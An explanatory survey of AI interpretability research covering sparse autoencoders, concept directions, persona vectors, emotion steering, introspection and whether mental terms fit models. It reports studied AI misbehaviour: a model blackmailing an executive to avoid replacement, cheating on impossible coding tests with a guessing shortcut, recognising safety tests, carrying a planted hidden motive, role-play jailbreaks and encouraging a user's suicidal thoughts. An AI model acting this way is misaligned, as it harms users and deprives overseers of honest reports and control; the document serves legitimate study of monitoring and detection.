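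Checking whether the features as a whole are the ones the model uses is harder, because nobody has a list of the correct features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong features, so good reconstruction is not enough reason to trust the features it finds. Recovering the features of real models may be easier or harder than in this artificial test.

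### Tracing circuits through features

Researchers could return to studying circuits by using features instead of neurons. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how a language model arrives at its answer to a particular prompt. To make one, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute trained to do similar calculations using sparse features. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones, remove the weak links and draw what remains as a network from the words of the prompt to the answer.

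In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with a feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check whether Claude had instead memorised the answer to the whole question, the researchers replaced its Texas features with those for California, and it answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of an intermediate step than Claude's own explanation would be, because Claude described the wrong method when it explained how it had added two numbers.

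Anthropic reported that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even for short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph also explains only one answer, and the model might reach a similar answer to another question in a different way. Researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, but Amodei expects a model to contain millions and says Anthropic is working on automating the search.

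### Finding a direction for honesty

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) start with a concept that matters for safety and look for the pattern of activity that corresponds to it, without asking which circuits produce the pattern. They liken mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view and their own approach to the Hopfieldian one, which they say had no counterpart in machine learning.

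Their basic method, linear artificial tomography, resembles a brain-scanning experiment. The researchers design a task that should involve a concept, record the model's activity during it, and fit a simple linear model to the recordings. To find a direction for a concept such as morality, they show the model various texts and ask it how much of the concept each one contains. For a process such as lying, they give the model the same task twice, once with an instruction to lie and once without.

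In an invented example with two neurons, a model processes two statements, first when instructed to be honest and then when instructed to be dishonest.

| | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | (9, 2) | (4, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Statement B | (3, 7) | (0, 3) | (3, 4) |

Neither neuron can identify honesty alone. The first is more active for the dishonest version of A than for the honest version of B, and the second is more active for the dishonest version of B than for the honest version of A. The average difference is (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction

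*v* = (0.8, 0.6)

The honesty score of any activity *a* is then *a* · *v* = 0.8*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*a*<sub>2</sub>. The honest versions score 8.4 and 6.6, and the dishonest ones 3.2 and 1.8, so a threshold of 5 separates them. If the model later produces the activity (2, 4) while writing an answer, the score is 4, so a monitor would flag the answer as possibly dishonest.

Real models have thousands of neurons in each layer, and researchers use many more examples. Zou and colleagues also replace the average with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences are largest. This method doesn't need labelled examples, which could help with concepts that people do not judge reliably.

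To change the model's behaviour, researchers can add the direction to its activity while it is writing, a technique called activation steering:

*a*′ = *a* + *kv*

Adding the direction with *k* = 3 changes the activity from (2, 4) to (4.4, 5.8) and raises its score from 4 to 7. Subtracting the direction should make the model less honest. Researchers can also remove the component along *v*, which changes the original activity to (−1.2, 1.6) and its score to zero. If the behaviour changes as expected in each case, the direction affects the model's honesty and doesn't just correlate with it. Too large a *k* can push the activity far outside its normal range and spoil the model's writing.

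Zou and colleagues used representation engineering to make models more honest, which raised their accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that can lead people, and models trained on people's writing, to repeat common misconceptions. The gain is possible because, as earlier research had found, a model often represents the right answer internally even when it gives a wrong one.

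The method's weak point is the choice of examples. A model that follows an instruction to lie is still doing what its user wants, so the resulting direction might represent playing a role or saying false things rather than an intention to deceive. A monitor based on it would then catch false statements but miss true ones that the model chose in order to mislead. Other researchers have since used the same approach to look for directions for character traits and emotions, where it is even harder to decide what the examples have in common.

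### The case against working from the bottom up

In May 2025, Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers) that research on mechanisms had been a poor investment. They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule in the atmosphere. Similarly, psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution.

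They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, can't fully capture what a model with terabytes of weights does. If it could, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any summary will tend to leave out the rare cases, which is where a system is most likely to do something dangerous.

This argument is persuasive against trying to understand a whole model, but safety researchers often have narrower questions, such as why a model gave one suspicious answer or whether it recognised that it was in a test. A short explanation might answer those. The argument also applies to representation engineering, since one number for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does.

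Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the bottom-up programme depends on the unproven assumption that people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle new inputs. They call this assumption explanatory optimism and think the programme would be hopeless without it. The curve detectors support the assumption for simple features, but there is no equally complete example for anything like deception.

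Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task, and their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. The second example is less relevant, since Davies and Khakzar class saliency maps with behaviourist methods, which relate inputs to outputs without trying to describe what happens in between.

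Both *Representation Engineering* and the article point out that networks often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. Zou and colleagues consider this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The finding shows that no single layer is essential to most of what a model does. But a network could have several circuits for the same task, each able to take over from another, so the finding makes circuits harder to identify but does not rule them out.

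### Google DeepMind's test

The article drew on a result from two months earlier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these were useful for anything besides interpretability. They chose the task of recognising harmful requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick a model into breaking its rules.

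Smith and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. A probe resembles the honesty score, but researchers train it on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues recorded activity from one layer of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 requests and tested them on another 3,850 from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

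| What the classifier could use | Result |
|---|---|
| The activity of all neurons in the layer (linear probe) | Nearly perfect, even on the new datasets and jailbreaks |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | Unable to fit even the training examples |
| About 20 features | Good on familiar kinds of request, clearly worse on new ones |
| Features from an autoencoder with further training on conversations | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
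| The autoencoder's complete reconstruction of the activity | Significantly worse than the linear probe on new requests |

The last result suggests the autoencoder threw away some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite result, because they thought a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

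The features did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests in the training data, such as a bracket at the end, that a classifier could have used as a shortcut. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe. However, they think they would eventually have found the problem without the features.

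This, together with disappointing results from other groups, persuaded the team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Another group had found that, on average across many datasets, classifiers built on them did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activity. Smith and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a feature for a general idea fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses further flaws. Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring unexplained failures.

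Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not improve a classifier, because a classifier that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new cases. He also does not count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use only its output and never examine the direction it found. On this view, the experiment shows that people can sometimes detect harmful requests without understanding the model, which is encouraging for safety and only slightly discouraging for sparse autoencoders.

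Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a good method should still have come close. The probe's success showed that information about harmful intent was present, but the autoencoder had not found a usable version of it. This criticism is fair, because researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would list all of a model's concepts. Marks had expected less, and treated the tool as an elaborate way of sorting activity into clusters.

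### What behaviour cannot reveal

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, between the DeepMind results and Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. He compares asking a model about its honesty to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan to check a model for signs of deceit, power-seeking and other problems before release. He would bet that such a scan will exist within five to ten years.

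Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their view, since an MRI scanner shows blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They have a point, because Amodei's argument is a reason to look inside a model but does not by itself show that anyone needs to understand circuits. Researchers can also look inside a model with a linear probe or a concept direction.

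The stronger argument for studying mechanisms is that it could help where the right examples do not exist. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, and so far these are mostly lies that researchers requested or deliberately trained into a model. Marks describes a related problem, in which one model tells people what it believes and another tells them what it thinks they believe. The two models give the same answers whenever people are right. When people are wrong, nobody knows which answer to label as correct, so it is hard to build a dataset that separates the two. Seeing which concepts a model used to reach its answer might make it possible to tell them apart without such a dataset.

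Marks and his colleagues tried this on a simpler problem. A classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies relied partly on their gender. The researchers identified the features related to gender by reading the text that activated them, then switched those features off. They needed no examples in which gender and profession pointed to different answers. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the problem was easier than he had thought, but maintains that few other methods could solve a harder version. One participant in the discussion suspected that researchers could usually create the missing examples if they put as much effort into that as into interpretability.

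Sparse features do not fully avoid the problem either. A person still has to recognise the relevant ones, and a sparse autoencoder may miss weak signals, as seems to have happened with part of the signal for harmful intent. Byrnes's concern that a system might keep learning after inspection applies to both circuits and directions.

Amodei's best practical evidence is an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning also worked well in an exercise of this kind. Such a search would be less useful for a flaw that arose in training without any obvious trace in the data.

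### From complete understanding to useful tools

The Google DeepMind team had already dropped one method, and by the end of 2025 its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead choose problems that matter for AGI safety, use whichever method works, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Nanda helped found the field, but the interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that he now considers its most ambitious vision "probably dead". He sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking.

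Anthropic has kept the larger ambition of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in the same year. If both happen on time, developers will have little opportunity to find out how the tools fail before they need them most.

In practice, the two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. A sparse autoencoder's features are directions in the activity of a whole population of neurons, as are Zou and colleagues' concepts, and researchers can steer a model with either. The main difference is whether researchers choose the concept beforehand or use an algorithm to find it. An algorithm can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Choosing the concept beforehand takes fewer resources and, on the evidence from DeepMind, is often more accurate for concepts that people can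 already illustrate with examples.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test less informative. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers worked on this problem in a version of Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. Testers can use steering to weaken the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. If it does, they have learned something that they would not have learned by questioning the model. If it does not, the model may be safe, or the steering direction may have captured only part of how it recognises a test.

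## Describing a model by its beliefs, emotions and character

People describe most of their worries about AI in mental terms, as when they say that a model recognises a safety test. Developers want to know whether a model is trying to deceive them, what it wants and what it expects to happen. Rules against fraud or manipulation likewise depend on what someone meant to do. A complete list of the circuits behind an answer would not settle these questions until somebody worked out which circuits added up to a belief or an intention.

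The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a list of the concepts active in a model would not show what the model believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an order to kill people or an order not to. Even a complete thought, such as "a war has broken out", could be something the model believes or something it wants.

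### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when mental terms are useful. He described predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program cannot calculate what the computer's transistors will do, but she can assume that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expect it to take an unprotected queen. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, there is no deeper question about whether the system really has beliefs.

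The intentional stance suits outside inspectors because they can use it without access to a model's weights, but the same behaviour can fit quite different beliefs and goals. A model that declines to blackmail someone during a test may object to blackmail, or it may suspect that it is being tested. Only a model that objects to blackmail is likely to decline in real use too.

Chalmers notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from theories based on behaviour alone. In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Nobody could know that much about a person's brain, but researchers who have an AI's weights face Lewis's problem in practice.

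### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that logs an AI's most important beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as it works. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also give the reasons for each belief or goal and the mechanism behind it.

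To write such a log, researchers need a theory of what makes a pattern of activity represent something. Most theories appeal to the information the pattern carries, how the rest of the system uses it, or both. A neuron carries information about edges if it fires when edges are present. The brain uses the neuron to represent edges if later stages respond to its firing as they should respond to an edge. Chalmers thinks that theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

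In early 2025, he judged that every popular method fell short:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which locates a stored fact so that researchers can edit it | After an edit, a model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave travel advice to match | It covers one fact at a time, and the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called" |
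| Probes | Which squares held black or white pieces, in a model trained on the board game Othello | Researchers must choose each statement and know when it is true, and there is no obvious way to probe for goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | Millions of concepts that nobody had to list beforehand | They seldom show how concepts combine into a statement, or whether the model believes it or wants it |
| Written reasoning (chain of thought) | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals | It can leave out or misstate the model's real reasons |

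Some researchers had begun to combine concepts into statements. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Together the probes could recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activity, but only the kinds of statement the researchers had prepared for.

Chalmers expected the work to take decades, but a method that produces something like a log arrived the following year. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They make two altered copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns the model's internal activity, *a*, into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that text:

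*a* → text → *â*

They train both copies to make *â* as close as possible to *a*, so the text has to carry information about the original activity. A related project, *Activation Oracles* (2025), trained models to answer any plain-language question about a model's activity.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes safety tests that used the method. In one test, Claude had the chance to take destructive actions while writing code. Claude never mentioned that this might be a test, but 16% of the method's explanations indicated that Claude suspected one. The figure was 26% for problems from a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

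In another experiment, auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who had the new tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while auditors with other tools did so less than 3% of the time.

The explanations can also be false. One cited a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. People can catch that kind of error by checking the original text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Anthropic's researchers therefore rely on themes that recur across explanations and look for confirmation by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each piece of activity it explains, so using it on everything a model does would take too much compute.

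As with sparse autoencoders, good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained a natural language autoencoder for the language model Qwen that recovered 70% of the variation in the model's activity, but many different texts could support a similar score, including texts with invented details. The figures for suspected tests are also less certain because the copy that writes the explanation is itself a capable language model. It might detect signs of a test in the activity and add a suspicion that the original model never had.

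### Directions for character

Other researchers study a model's character, which is less specific than its beliefs but may predict how it will behave across many conversations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can find such a direction automatically from a short description of the trait. They compare answers that show the trait with answers that do not, much as Zou and colleagues had done for honesty. Developers can use the direction to monitor or suppress the trait, including after further training has accidentally changed the model's character.

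Researchers usually measure the effect of a persona vector by having another model score the answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, compares a model's trait scores with and without steering. The researchers still choose the name of the trait. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), training a model on human examples moved its answers 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite" and 1.5 towards "evil". Blunt advice could plausibly produce both shifts without any wish to do harm, and the paper treats the names as labels for measurements, not as psychological assessments.

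Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a model's whole character. Developers train language models to speak as a helpful assistant, but the models have already learned to imitate many other characters from text. The researchers took three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, and proceeded as follows:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a hermit and a ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions, which made 1,200 answers per role.
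2. They had another model pick out the answers that fitted the role, and averaged the internal activity during those answers.
3. They subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's normal answers.

The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, closely matches the main way the roles differ. Reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant and asked it to be an economist, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Without steering, it wrote that Alibaba had developed it.

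Models also move along the axis when nobody steers them. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant's end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. In one case, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

To test whether drift makes harm more likely, the researchers gave the models 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models tended to give more harmful answers the further an opening moved them from the assistant character (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The relationship is only moderate because some characters far from the assistant are harmless. Playing an angel moved models about as far from the assistant as playing a demon did, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

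Lu and colleagues then limited how far Qwen and Llama could drift. At each of several layers, they changed the activity *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − *v* min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

where *v* is the direction of the axis, with length 1, and τ is the lowest position they allow. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2*v* and brings it back to 5. If the model is at 6, nothing changes.

They tested this with jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without the limit, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 5% for the same requests without a role. The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. That figure may be a little too high, because the researchers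 chose the best settings using the same kinds of test. The method also can't prevent harm that a model does while fully in character as the assistant.

### Emotion concepts and blackmail

Emotions matter for safety if they change what a model does under pressure. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns also prominent in neutral text.

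The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, the activity along these directions changed. The directions also influenced the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, then rated each activity by its wins and losses, as chess players are rated. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

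The most striking results came from a test in which the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another AI would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one recognised the test so often that it never attempted blackmail.

| Change to the model's activity | Rate of blackmail |
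|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

They found a similar effect on cheating. In seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly reduced "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. One task was to sum a long list of numbers impossibly fast. The model wrote a program that checked the first few numbers for a regular pattern and guessed the total from a formula. With "desperate" increased, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the warning.

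Developers could not make a model safe just by making it more cheerful. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while weakening "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model had fewer moral doubts. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsh. When a user claimed to paint future events, the model normally suggested coincidence, but strengthening "loving" made it tell him he had a gift.

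Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring these directions while a model is in use and checking its work more carefully when "desperate" or "angry" is unusually strong. They have shown that the directions affect behaviour in tests, but not how well such a monitor would work in practice. They also warn against punishing a model for expressing negative emotions, because this might teach it to hide them.

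### Whether these are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that concepts of emotion influence it much as emotions influence people. They do not claim that it feels anything. They found that the directions follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story, and they found no lasting mood.

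The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even the cautious term is too strong. In their view, an emotion must involve both interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and it lasts until the danger has passed. They accept that the model evaluates situations somewhat as people do, but see no evidence of such a reorganisation. They also argue that finding one consistent pattern in the model for each emotion counts against the claim. An analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent, specific pattern for particular emotions in people, so a stable pattern for "fear" in the model looks more like knowledge of what the word means.

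Goldenberg and Gross's objection to the term is persuasive, but their claim that the model's attention does not narrow goes beyond the evidence, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not report testing this. A transformer's structure is fixed, but the words it attends to depend on its current activity, so a concept such as desperation could in principle change what it attends to. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of sustained changes in attention, speed and type of response. They do not require a body, and they point out that a frightened crowd can show these changes without being a single organism.

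Without settling the dispute over the word "desperate", a safety monitor can use the fact that strong "desperate" activity makes cheating more likely. The dispute matters more when someone uses the word to predict something else, for instance that the model will still be desperate ten minutes later.

### Asking a model about itself

Monitoring would be easier if models could report their own states accurately. Claude's false account of how it adds numbers shows that they often can't, but it does not show that they never can. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

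- It is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registered the state before putting it into words, rather than simply having an urge to say a certain word.

Lindsey tested this by steering models towards a word such as "bread" and asking whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

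In another experiment, Lindsey tested the model's reports of its own intentions. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he had added the direction for "bread" while it was reading the sentence, it more often said it had intended the word, and made up a reason. Adding the direction after the forced answer had no such effect. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, but the experiment also shows how easily a model can claim a false intention and give a plausible explanation for it.

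*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar ability in open models and traced its origin. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma 3 reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, began to distinguish the two cases when developers trained it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The researchers also found a circuit in Gemma in which some features respond to unusual activity and suppress others that would make the model answer "no".

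Removing a direction linked to refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore deny that anything is going on inside it because it was trained to do so. This is a problem for using its answers in safety checks, but it also suggests that better training could make them more informative.

All these experiments put a concept into a model artificially, so they do not show that models can report goals that arose in ordinary training. Lindsey adds that better introspection might help a model deceive people.

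### What psychological tests add, and where they mislead

Researchers can also study a model as a psychologist studies a person, by designing situations and recording what the model does. This approach is sometimes called machine psychology. Its best contribution is careful comparison, which let Ku and colleagues detect a gender bias in GPT-4 that the model's answers to direct questions did not show.

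Tests made for people also rest on assumptions that may not hold for a model. A personality questionnaire relies on the person being much the same next week. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The same questionnaire could therefore give different results during a coding task and after an emotional conversation. A tester would have to repeat it in many settings before calling the result the model's character.

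Self-report questions have a similar weakness. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts. It said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept, so the yes answers alone are weak evidence that the model often noticed the injection.

A model may also recognise the test it is given. Published questionnaires and their scoring rules are probably in its training data, and Anthropic's results suggest that Claude often recognises safety tests without saying so. People in psychology experiments sometimes guess the purpose too, but they have not usually read most of the field's publications. Writing new test items and hiding the test's purpose both help, though they will help less as models get better at recognising tests.

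### Objections to mental terms

A probe, like a decoder of brain recordings, can find information that the system never uses. To test whether the Othello model used its representation of the board, researchers altered its activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, and the model chose moves that suited the altered board. This showed that the model used the information, and steering showed the same for "desperate". Nobody has run an equivalent test for most of what natural language autoencoders report.

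Human categories might also fit an AI badly. Chalmers replies that researchers can start with simple terms and refine them. Even a thermostat has a kind of goal, since it acts to bring the room to a set temperature, and one can say so without deciding whether it has a mind. He expects researchers to invent better categories than "belief" and "desire" as they learn more.

The reply is reasonable, but current methods make such discoveries difficult because most start from a list of human words. A search for 171 named emotions, for example, cannot find a state that has no name. Lindsey also injected directions that did not correspond to any known concept. Opus 4.1 sometimes detected them, but its names for them, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", followed no apparent pattern. He suspects these answers were made up. A model asked to describe an unfamiliar state in English may have no better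 option.

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland argued, more radically, that beliefs and desires belong to a crude everyday theory that may be wrong even about people. The brain-imaging evidence that Goldenberg and Gross cite offers some support for this view about emotions. Chalmers answers that what people and AI systems do is hard to explain without something like beliefs and goals. An account of every calculation might predict an action perfectly without showing why the system took it or what it would do in a slightly different situation. This is a strong argument for using such terms, but it does not show that a brain or a network contains a separate part for each belief.

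Mental terms can also lead people to assume too much about a model. Someone who hears that a model is "honest" may trust it too much in situations nobody has tested, and someone who hears that it is "desperate" may assume it is suffering. Researchers can reduce the risk by saying what they measured, for example that activity along a certain direction rose during failed attempts. But a mental term is useful because it suggests what to expect in new cases, so removing all its implications would make it much less useful. The practical solution is to test the implications that matter most.

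### Evidence for a belief or an intention

According to Chalmers, a system that wants something will do what it believes will bring it about, and this principle is close to the definition of belief and desire. It suggests a test for whether a model believes, for instance, that a security camera is off. Some pattern in the model's activity should track whether the camera is off, across different wordings and sources of information. Altering that pattern should change both what the model plans and what it says about the camera. The change should also depend on the model's goals. If the altered pattern represents the camera as off, a model with something to hide should become bolder, while a model assigned to guard the building should report a fault.

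The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower meets only part of this standard. The model's travel advice changed to match the new location, but it could not name the tower when the question started from Rome. Chalmers compares such cases to people who half-believe something and act on it in some situations but not others. It would be more accurate to describe where a model relies on the fact than to say that the model either believes it or does not.

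Showing that a model intends to deceive takes more evidence than showing that it has a belief. The model would have to represent the truth, expect its answer to make someone believe something false, and give the answer for that reason. Researchers could test the last part by changing what the model thinks the other person knows. If the model thinks that person has seen the camera footage, it should expect a lie about the footage to fail, so a model that intends to deceive should stop lying or try something else. A model that is mistaken about the footage would give the same wrong answer either way.

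How much of this evidence people need depends on how they will use it. A monitor that flags suspicious answers for human review can reasonably act on a single direction, because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. A developer who wants to release a powerful model on the grounds that it does not intend to deceive anyone should first run many versions of the experiment with the footage and check that the model did not recognise them as tests.
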